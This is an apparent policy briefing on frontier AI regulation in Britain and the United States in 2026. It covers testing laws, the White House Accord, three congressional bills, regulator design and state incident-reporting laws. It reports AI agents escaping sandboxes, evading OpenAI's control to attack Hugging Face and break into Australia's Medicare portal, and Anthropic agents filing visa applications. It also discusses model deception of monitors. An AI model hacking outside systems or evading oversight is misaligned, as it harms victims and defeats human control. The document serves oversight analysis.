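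The government has also proposed that information shared abroad under the bill go only to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This should reassure developers who worry about their secrets. It would still let the government warn a country such as Australia about a break-in like the one at its Medicare portal.

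Since Burnham broke up the science and technology department, different ministers have been responsible for AI and cyber security. Pinsent Masons quoted James Morris, head of the cyber think tank CSBR, as warning that the split could stall the bill, but the bill has kept moving so far.

Some MPs want the same bill to go further. An amendment from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would let the government shut down data centres in an AI emergency, according to Computer Weekly.

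### The committee's ten gaps

Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, chairs the Commons committee that has pressed hardest for a law. On 13 October it heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their testimony to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before questioning AISI and senior officials. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced a long-term inquiry the next day, and the first report followed in November. Seven of the committee's eleven members are from the governing party, so the government cannot easily dismiss the report as opposition politics.

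The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that safety rules would help economic growth. It cites estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and says this will not happen if people don't trust the technology. The argument is plausible, but the £400 billion is an estimate of AI's total possible contribution, and nobody has measured how much of it depends on regulation.

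The table lists the committee's ten gaps. The examples come from the events of 2026, many of them outside Britain.

| Gap in the UK's framework | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|
| No definition of harms and acceptable risks | AISI's hardest hacking test fell to two OpenAI models, and no rule said what should follow |
| No statutory access to models | Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests |
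| No independent verification of safety claims | METR could review Anthropic's claims only with its consent |
| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | An unreleased research model drove most of the attack on Hugging Face |
| No safety evidence required before release | AISI's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra came out two weeks after the launch |
| No mandatory incident reporting | OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare portal |
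| No power to restrict or halt deployment | AISI can only advise developers and ministers |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Moonshot cannot recall Kimi K3 |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their systems |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Former employees of two developers gave MPs their warnings after they had left |

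The committee makes recommendations on every gap. Those on access and on evidence before release would both give the government more information about new models. With a legal right of access, AISI would examine a model itself, whereas a duty to provide evidence would require the developer to show why it believed the model was safe, and officials or outside experts would check the argument.

Access is better for finding out what a model can do, because AISI can design its own tests and does not have to trust the company's. Evidence from the developer is better for rare behaviour, which may show up only in the developer's much larger number of runs. A duty to provide evidence could also cover what happened during training and internal use, such as whether agents escaped their sandbox and how long it took anyone to notice. AISI would be unlikely to discover that by testing the finished model.

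The committee's summary uses the phrase "safety-proof evidence", which sets a high bar. Anthropic's risk report, one of the most detailed safety arguments any developer has published, fell well short of it in METR's review. A law that required proof would probably keep every frontier model off the market, while requiring only a document would let them all through. Parliament would first have to say how much risk is acceptable, which is the first gap on the list. This will be difficult because experts still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are (Rough 2026, *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs).

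Besides testing, the committee proposes new rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The general duty would work much like British law on safety at work, where employers decide how to protect people and may have to defend their choices in court. It would give developers a reason to want a record of thorough outside testing, though it would not by itself give AISI access to anything. By convention, the government should reply to the report by about mid-January 2027.

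### Would a testing law cost Britain access?

On 5 December, Metreweli called for independent testing before release to become an established requirement, as in aviation and medicine. Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds responded to the idea of compulsory testing in a BBC interview the next day. He worried that Britain might legislate and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models" as a result (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He said no single country could pass such a law on its own, and that having rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules.

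A testing law could lead companies to keep new models out of the British market, so that businesses and public services could not buy them, or to stop showing models to AISI early. Reynolds was talking mainly about the market, while the officials in the Guardian's report were worried about AISI's early access.

A company would leave the British market only if complying cost more than its British sales were worth. AISI's hardest hacking test of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days, and a test that short costs a developer little. Developers have more reason to fear an open-ended delay or a regulator that can block a launch on unclear grounds. The risk of losing models therefore depends heavily on the law's terms, but Reynolds treats all such laws alike.

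The best figures on this come from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation whose work Smith cites. It found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the European Union. Smith blames regulatory friction, but Britain had no law on frontier AI, so the 7% must have other causes, such as data protection rules or commercial choice. The EU has an AI law and stricter rules for large technology companies. If those rules explain the whole four-point difference between the EU and the UK, they led developers to delay or withhold about one release in 25.

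Those figures suggest that a British law would more often delay a model than keep it out of the UK, but even a delay can matter. In two pilot programmes, government staff used AI to find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments, according to Narayan's statement to Parliament. If a new model is much better at finding such flaws, attackers elsewhere may have it from the first day while British defenders wait. This is a good reason to keep any compulsory test short, but a weaker reason to have no test, since attackers might use the same model.

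A stronger objection is that a legal duty could damage AISI's early access. Developers now show AISI versions of their models with the filters off, and they can be frank because AISI cannot punish them. If its findings could lead to a ban, a company's lawyers would probably want a say in what AISI sees, and the company might then hand over only what the law requires. Parliament could reduce this risk by keeping AISI as a technical adviser and giving any enforcement powers to another body, but developers would still know that AISI might pass its findings on.

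But the events of September show that voluntary access is unreliable too. Britain had no testing law when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests, or when the White House asked for new models to be held back. A law would at least make access a condition of selling in Britain, so AISI would not depend on a company's goodwill before each launch.

A British law could not overrule Washington. If the White House told OpenAI to keep a model from AISI while British law required a test, OpenAI would have to disobey one government or stay out of the British market. AISI lost some weeks of testing because of the hold in September, and under a strict law the same hold could have kept the models out of the country altogether. Reynolds's argument is much more convincing for this case than for a company that simply dislikes paperwork. A law could allow for such a conflict by letting ministers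 waive the test or accept American results, but if they waived it whenever Washington objected, Britain would be roughly where it is now.

Byrne replies to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is plainly right in law. Britain sets safety rules for imported medicines and cars wherever the manufacturer is based. Whether AI companies would accept British terms depends on Britain's leverage, which is limited. Britain accounts for about 3% of the world economy, so companies would rather keep the market but could do without it for a few months. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, which puts many of its staff and records within reach of British courts, even though its parent company is American.

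The government also wants to put pressure on suppliers through their customers. In August it proposed amendments to the same cyber security bill that would let a senior minister order essential services to stop buying from a particular supplier or to disable equipment they already have. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, explains that these powers adapt the ones Britain used against the Chinese company Huawei, and that ministers would not have to name the supplier in public. The proposal concerns national security and is not aimed at AI developers, but it could presumably cover them. British regulators could then give an order to a water company in Britain instead of having to enforce one in California, although the water company would lose the model too.

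These measures work poorly for open-weight models, which British users can download regardless of what the developer has agreed with AISI. A law could stop British companies from offering such a model as a service, but AISI would still have to wait until its release to test it, like everyone else. The committee expects cheap Chinese open-weight models to spread widely, so a testing duty would apply most strictly to the American companies that already cooperate most.

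Reynolds's argument is also awkward for his own government. If a legal power to test foreign developers' models would drive those developers away, the clause of 19 October carries some of that risk, since Smith reads it as allowing such tests. Ministers could answer that a reserve power burdens developers less than a duty that applies to every launch. That is true, but it means they already accept that Britain can, at least within limits, legislate for foreign developers without losing their models.

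The threat to access is therefore a good argument against a broad or slow testing law, but a much weaker one against a narrow duty. This duty might require developers to give AISI a model for a fixed number of days before they sell it in Britain, and let them launch when the time is up. It would have covered Mythos 5.1. It would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, but a requirement to hand over evidence about training and internal testing could have revealed some of them sooner.

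### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Burnham wants to start with an international agreement. On 30 November he appeared before the Liaison Committee, where select committee chairs question the prime minister. Byrne asked him about companies that use AI to improve AI without humans involved. Burnham replied by reading from a letter AISI had sent him the day before, in which it warned that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" and that this seemed to be speeding up development. The exchange appears in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham called the exchange the start of a new conversation about AI.

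Burnham's proposal is a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Its principle would be that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four areas: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Business Quarter reports that Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections in Britain before the talks finish.

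The G20 is a sensible place to try, because both the United States and China belong to it. A rule that both accepted would cover nearly all frontier developers, and no company could avoid it by skipping the British market. It would also answer Reynolds's objection, since Britain would not be acting alone. But Britain may find it hard to get agreement, because the G20 works by consensus and either country could block the text or water it down. In September the White House wanted to see American models before AISI did, and CAISI's remit includes resisting foreign regulation that it considers burdensome.

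A compact would also bind less than a law. The G20 cannot pass laws and has no court, and its declarations are political promises between governments. A minister who broke one might face criticism from other countries, but a developer would have no new duty until its own government legislated. OpenAI could ignore the Manchester Compact without breaking the law, just as some developers ignored the promise they made at Bletchley Park. An international treaty would be stronger because it binds the countries that ratify it. Byrne's committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure such a treaty in 2027, so it supports Burnham's international effort but wants more from it.

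Independent checks would be the most valuable part of the compact and the hardest to agree, because the United States and China would have to let outsiders confirm claims about models that both regard as strategic assets. Narayan has said the government will explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help verify such claims. In principle, special features in the chips could show roughly how much computing a training run had used without revealing the model itself. This could help enforce a limit on training, but it would not show whether agents had broken into someone else's systems, so it would not replace incident reports or access to models.

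Timing is another weakness. G20 leaders usually meet towards the end of the year, so an agreement might not come until late 2027, and national laws would take longer. Several more generations of models will probably appear before a compact has any effect on developers.

The compact and a British law would complement each other, although ministers tend to present them as alternatives. If the G20 agreed on independent checks, Britain would still need a law to require them of companies that sell there. Passing that law first would give British negotiators a working example to show other governments. At present, they would be asking others to require tests that Britain leaves voluntary.

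## Who should be able to approve, audit or stop a model

Even a compulsory test is useful only if someone can act on the result. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, made this point in a Commons debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, saying that AISI's analysis of models before release had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. The minister had just told MPs that Britain regulates AI at the point of use and has taken powers to bring more chatbots under its rules on illegal content. AISI concentrates on security, so it may never have looked for this problem. If AISI had found the problem, it could only have told the developer and ministers.

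There are four main ways to connect a model's test results to a decision about it. The developer can decide for itself and publish its reasons. An outside auditor can check the developer's claims. A law can require a regulator's approval before release. Government evaluators can work inside the company and test models as it builds them. A law can combine these, for instance by having auditors collect the evidence a regulator uses to decide. Auditors and embedded evaluators mainly give outsiders better information. Neither can stop a model unless a law gives that power to them or to someone they report to.

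### The White House Accord

The US government has so far let developers decide, with a promise of outside audits. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a "morally binding" pact also reported as the Joint Commitment On Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The list includes no one from Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer.

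The Accord describes four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that its models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
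4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer covers training, which a rule about release would miss. The second might have helped at OpenAI, where a monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and staff let the test continue. But all the reports go to the company's own board. The Accord has no enforcer or penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements.

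Listed companies use much the same structure for their accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. However, the law requires those audits, accounting standards define what the auditor has to check, and regulators can punish both the company and the auditor. The Accord has no equivalent legal requirement, standards or penalties. Its companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

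Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the pact only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu also notes that the New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the executives who could have acted had already been warned, and a better internal test would not have changed the outcome.

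Also on 29 September, one senator blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. Its supporters had tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which avoids a vote but fails if any senator objects, so the objection does not show how many senators were for or against the bill.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the administration's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hiring auditors will not by itself solve the limited access and missing standards that METR encountered in its reviews of Anthropic.

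### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would replace these promises with legal duties. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has revised her FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from three House members, including Celeste Maloy, a Republican. According to Hashim and colleagues, each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

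| Bill | Models covered | Who evaluates | Power to block | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | July version: frontier models from developers with revenue above $50 million | Independent verification organisations, licensed by the government in the July version | July version: emergency orders against an imminent catastrophic risk | July version barred new state duties on catastrophic risk; revised version leaves stronger state laws in place |
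| MONITOR Act | Advanced models, before release | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models, before internal use and before release | Government staff inside the company | Commerce secretary can block a release or issue an emergency halt | Leaves stronger state laws in place |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan published a summary of the revised version on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. PolicyRisk, a service that summarises legislation, says the July version would require developers above the thresholds to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. The government would license the auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest.

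The July version also spelled out the emergency power. The Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that a developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the commerce secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. No other federal body could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If this had been law in June, the government would have found it much harder to use export controls against Anthropic on those grounds, although it could still have given a different reason.

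That power had a high threshold. According to PolicyRisk, a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), includes among the relevant dangers a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. The attack on Hugging Face involved both but apparently came nowhere near that scale of damage. The commerce secretary could therefore have acted only if they believed the same agents were about to do something far worse.

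The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. Private organisations would check the models, but no advanced model could go on sale until the government approved it. Hashim and colleagues think this would formalise what the Trump administration already does. Because the approval applies to release, it would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

The SAFE AI Act would have covered that model. Government evaluators would test models before internal use, and the models would have to meet government standards. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have missed the agents' message board in May, as the company's leaders did. But the evaluators could have reported the 27 June alert to someone outside the company, which the on-call staff had no duty to do.

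The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISSI limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, limit the computing and other resources used to develop them, and require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISSI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which models develop their successors without people. These powers go well beyond deciding on individual releases, and Congress may find them harder to accept.

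The draft also makes developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Under such a rule, Hugging Face would presumably have had a claim against OpenAI. Liability does not stop a model in advance, but it gives developers a financial reason to take warnings seriously, and it applies even if no test was due and nobody foresaw the problem.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency power would start almost immediately. If Congress passed the Act in March 2027, evaluators would begin work around September 2028. OpenAI's models took less than five months to go from failing Zero Energy to solving it every time, so an earlier start for the largest developers would be reasonable, even if the government had only a few evaluators ready.

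The position on state law has changed most. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered an early draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, which would have overridden state rules for three years. In a July statement from the Office of Representative Obernolte, a supporter, Scott Peters, praised their bill for replacing a "fifty-state patchwork" with uniform standards. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and create a power to block models.

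Two days after that report, a coalition of campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders to oppose such a trade. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the groups ask for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states can exceed. The December proposals are closer to the coalition's position on state law, though this may reduce industry support for them. Obernolte, who led the July bill with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised one.

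None of the three bills is likely to become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

### A British regulator separate from AISI

Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also proposes a regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause or ban models. The committee argues that the government must decide which risks society should accept, because it answers to Parliament. AISI's scientists can measure how often a model breaks into a network, but whether that is too often, given what the model can do for hospitals and businesses, is a political question.

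There are also practical reasons to separate testing from the power to ban models. A body that designs a test and then bans a model for failing it has an incentive to defend the test. Separation would help keep developers as open with AISI as they are now.

ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes instead to make AISI the regulator, with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. The best reason for this is that AISI already has the specialists. A second body would have to compete with it for the same few people or rely on its reports. A regulator that does not understand how a test works will find it hard to judge a developer's claim that the test was unfair, and each question it sends back to AISI takes time.

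ControlAI wrote its proposal before AISI moved to the Cabinet Office. Being close to the prime minister helps AISI as an adviser, but it would be awkward if AISI became a regulator, because the prime minister might be negotiating an investment with a company whose model AISI was reviewing. Parliament would probably have to move AISI out of the Cabinet Office before giving it the power to ban anything.

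Keeping AISI separate from the regulator looks better for Britain, provided the regulator employs some technical staff and the law makes AISI hand over serious findings by a fixed deadline. Without the deadline, both organisations could fail to act on a dangerous result, much as OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal sat in an inbox in Australia.

Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, opposed a single AI regulator for Britain in a June debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026). He wanted existing regulators to apply common principles alongside their duties to support growth. This works for a hospital's use of AI, because a health regulator already oversees the hospital, but no existing regulator oversees how a developer trains a model or uses it internally.

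The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new oversight body "with teeth" that covers the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Such a body would oversee far more companies than a frontier regulator, and might give too little attention to decisions on a few frontier models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* suggests that a frontier regulator may eventually be needed, and mentions interim powers for ministers as one option. Ministers could use such powers sooner, but they would be making technical decisions under political pressure.

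### A high test score two weeks before launch

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on 15 March. In a test on 1 March, with its filters off, the model breaks into a simulated company network in six out of ten runs, and the threshold for concern is five. Customers will get a version with filters that should block most hacking requests, so the score alone does not show that the launch would be dangerous.

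First, ten runs are too few. A model with a true success rate of 40% would succeed in six or more of ten runs about one time in six. The developer does another 40 runs. At the median price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, these would cost about $7,000, and many could be done at the same time. By 4 March the model has succeeded in 34 of 50 runs, clearly above the threshold. Eleven days remain to decide whether the filters are good enough.

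**The developer decides.** The company's safety team learns of the score first and tells the executives. The team attacks the filters for a week without finding a general way around them, and the company launches on time with a report explaining its reasons. Outsiders learn of the score on launch day, unless the company has agreed to tell the government earlier. This approach avoids delay, but the people who decide would lose money by waiting, and nobody outside the company can challenge a weak argument before customers have the model. If an attacker gets past the filters on 20 March, the company can still withdraw the model, but the attacker will already have used it.

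**An auditor checks.** With yearly audits, as in the July FRONTIER Act, an auditor who last visited in January might not see the score until the following January. An audit before each launch would avoid this, but eleven days leaves little time for one. For comparison, METR published its review of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October. An auditor in a hurry would have to rely mostly on the developer's own test runs. If the auditor advises another month of work on the filters, under the Accord that advice goes to a committee of the board, and the company can launch anyway without telling the public that the auditor objected. A law could fix this by requiring the auditor to send such an objection to the regulator.

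**A regulator must approve.** The developer sends the regulator its results on 4 March. If the regulator has 30 days, the decision may come as late as 3 April, 19 days after the planned launch. Officials might approve the model because they lack the skill to find a weakness in the filters, and customers would then trust it more than they should. They might also refuse too readily, since the public will blame them for an attack but probably not for a delay. A refusal would leave people who defend hospitals and other networks without a useful tool. The law must also set out what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Officials could block a model by doing nothing if the default were refusal, but a default of approval would let through models that nobody had examined.

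**Government evaluators work inside the company.** They see the score on 1 March, or have already seen a similar one when they tested the model before staff began using it. They know the model and can start on the filters immediately, so the commerce secretary could realistically decide by 15 March. But evaluators who have worked beside the developer's staff for months may come to share their confidence. The secretary could also ignore a warning about a favoured company or use a minor one against a company the president dislikes.

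Much of the delay in the approval case comes from testing late. A developer that knew it needed 30 days would run the test in January, but on an unfinished version of the model, and someone would have to check that the result still held in March. The embedded evaluators could do this more easily because they can follow the model as it changes. They would also know the score if the company cancelled the launch and kept the model for its own use. If approval were required only at release, the regulator might never learn the score.

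Approving a model before release is of little help if someone later finds a way past its filters. The government would then need a power like the SAFE AI Act's emergency halt.

### Cost and scarce expertise

Running the tests is cheap compared with paying people to interpret them. Placing ten government evaluators at each of five developers would take 50 people. At $200,000 each, they would use up CAISSI's entire $10 million budget, leaving nothing for computing or the centre's other work. Congress would have to provide much more money or charge developers fees, as it does for drug companies that apply to the Food and Drug Administration. Revenue thresholds like those in the July FRONTIER Act would keep the burden off universities and most start-ups.

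More funding would not immediately increase the number of experts. Developers, testing firms and government institutes all recruit from the same small group, and developers can usually pay the most. A sudden requirement for audits could lead to superficial ones, because companies facing a deadline will hire whoever is available. The July bill therefore asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to monitor whether there were enough auditors. Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks the shortage gives the UK an opportunity to become a leading exporter of AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems.

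Scarcity is a good reason to begin with the few companies that build the most capable models, but not to leave everything to the developers, whose staff are at least as busy and have less freedom to object.

### Capture by the industry

A regulator may come to serve the companies it oversees. In 2024 a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of this in AI, according to SCL, a British society for technology law. In a September 2026 letter to Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, raised the case of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it involving AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked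 what checks the government had made.

Companies can also influence the law before a regulator exists. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. Anthropic had publicly supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, so lawmakers should compare a company's general statements with the text it proposes.

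Regulatory capture is a reason to design oversight carefully, but not to leave the decision to developers, because self-regulation gives a company the same control that capture would. A law could forbid auditors from holding shares in the developer or selling it other services, and require the government to assign them so that they do not depend on the developer for their next contract. Evaluators who work inside a company could rotate every year or two, but they would lose some of the familiarity that makes them quick. Publishing decisions and dissenting opinions would help limit industry pressure and political favouritism, though some technical details would have to stay secret.

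### Models that anyone can download

None of the four designs can do much about a foreign open-weight model, and a slow approval system might even push customers towards one.

However, such models still trail the leading closed ones in AISI's tests. If an approval process blocks a dangerous closed model, network defenders gain some months to fix weaknesses before a comparable model becomes freely available. That time helps them only if they can use the closed model or its findings, which is a reason to give trusted defenders early access rather than ban the model completely.

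For a developer within the government's reach, approval matters most when it plans to publish the weights. If the imaginary model were open-weight, an emergency order on 20 March would come too late, since people would already have copies and could remove the safeguards. The score of 34 out of 50 with the filters off would then fairly describe what the public was about to receive. A regulator could reasonably allow a hosted launch while it examined the filters further, but still refuse to let the company publish the weights.

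## What state laws require developers to report

A government can use an emergency power only if it finds out that something has gone wrong. In the United States, only California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers to report AI incidents. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the other two reporting duties start a year later. All three define a reportable incident in the same way. The definition is so narrow that no break-in by AI agents has clearly met it (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

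### Which developers the laws cover

SB 53 applies to every "frontier developer", meaning a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also counts computing used for later fine-tuning toward this threshold. The law applies even if the developer doesn't release the model, so it could cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack if that model's training passed the threshold.

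Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only a "large frontier developer" faces the law's fines for failing to do so. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

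New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025. It originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Amendments then brought in California's two thresholds (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). California's SB 53 has no such limit and may reach developers based outside California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

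Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026. He said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported. Its thresholds match those in the other two states, so the same few companies will have to comply in all three. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as an emerging common model for state regulation.

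### Four kinds of reportable incident

Under all three laws, a critical safety incident is one of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and a person dies or is hurt as a result (the weights clause).
2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm (the catastrophe clause).
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury (the loss-of-control clause).
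4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, and the way it does so demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk (the deception clause). This does not apply to deception in an evaluation designed to bring it out.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Property includes intangible things such as data, but a fall in a company's share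 price does not count as property damage.

These thresholds produce odd results. A developer must report losing control of a model if one person is hurt, but it need not report an agent's theft of $900 million if nobody is hurt, unless the agent also deceived the developer in the way the deception clause describes.

### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

The table is based on the three statutes, including the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

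| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Same, if the model has a link to New York | Same as California |
| Who can be fined for not reporting | Those with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from having facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief |
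| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Recipient of normal reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Same | Same |
| First yearly summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
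| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |
| Reporting duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

When a deadline starts may matter as much as how long it is. Suppose a developer's staff see strong signs of an incident on 1 March but finish their investigation on 22 March. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on 22 March and had until 6 April to report it. In New York or Illinois, the report would be due on 4 March if the early signs were enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

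The report can be very short. On California's form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to explain the cause or hand over logs, and these laws do not require it to tell the victim.

California's legislature justified keeping reports secret by saying they could contain information that threatens public safety or hampers the response to an incident. The state may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", a broader phrase that could include foreign governments.

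SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. Employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe their company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. An employee who only thought a test was getting out of control might not qualify.

The Illinois audits will not fill all these gaps. Auditors must have no financial interest in the developer, and they can see unredacted versions of what it publishes. But the statute requires them to check compliance with the section on safety frameworks and transparency, and the duty to report incidents is in another section. Auditors will look at how a company plans to identify incidents, but they may not check whether it reported the ones it had.

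### Three incidents under California's definition

The table applies each clause of SB 53 to three very different events: OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, its agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal, and the visa applications filed by Anthropic's agents. It assumes that the models were above the computing threshold.

| Clause | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Visa applications |
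|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Not met: no injury | Not met: no injury | Not met: no access to weights, no injury |
| Catastrophe | Conduct fits, but harm far too small | Conduct fits, but harm far too small | Neither conduct nor harm fits |
| Loss of control | Control arguably lost, but no injury | Control arguably lost, but no injury | Control arguably lost, but no injury |
| Deception | Arguable | Not met: no known deception of OpenAI | Not met: no known deception of Anthropic |

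At Hugging Face, agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control, which is the kind of conduct the catastrophe clause covers. But nobody was hurt, and nothing in the published accounts suggests damage close to $1 billion. The clause requires harm that comes from a catastrophic risk becoming reality, and a risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss has not become reality if neither has happened. A lawyer could argue that a smaller harm is enough because the clause sets no minimum, but this requirement makes the argument weak.

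The injury requirement also applies to SB 53's loss-of-control clause. The law does not define loss of control, and people can reasonably disagree about whether OpenAI lost control of its agents in July, but the answer matters under this law only if someone was hurt.

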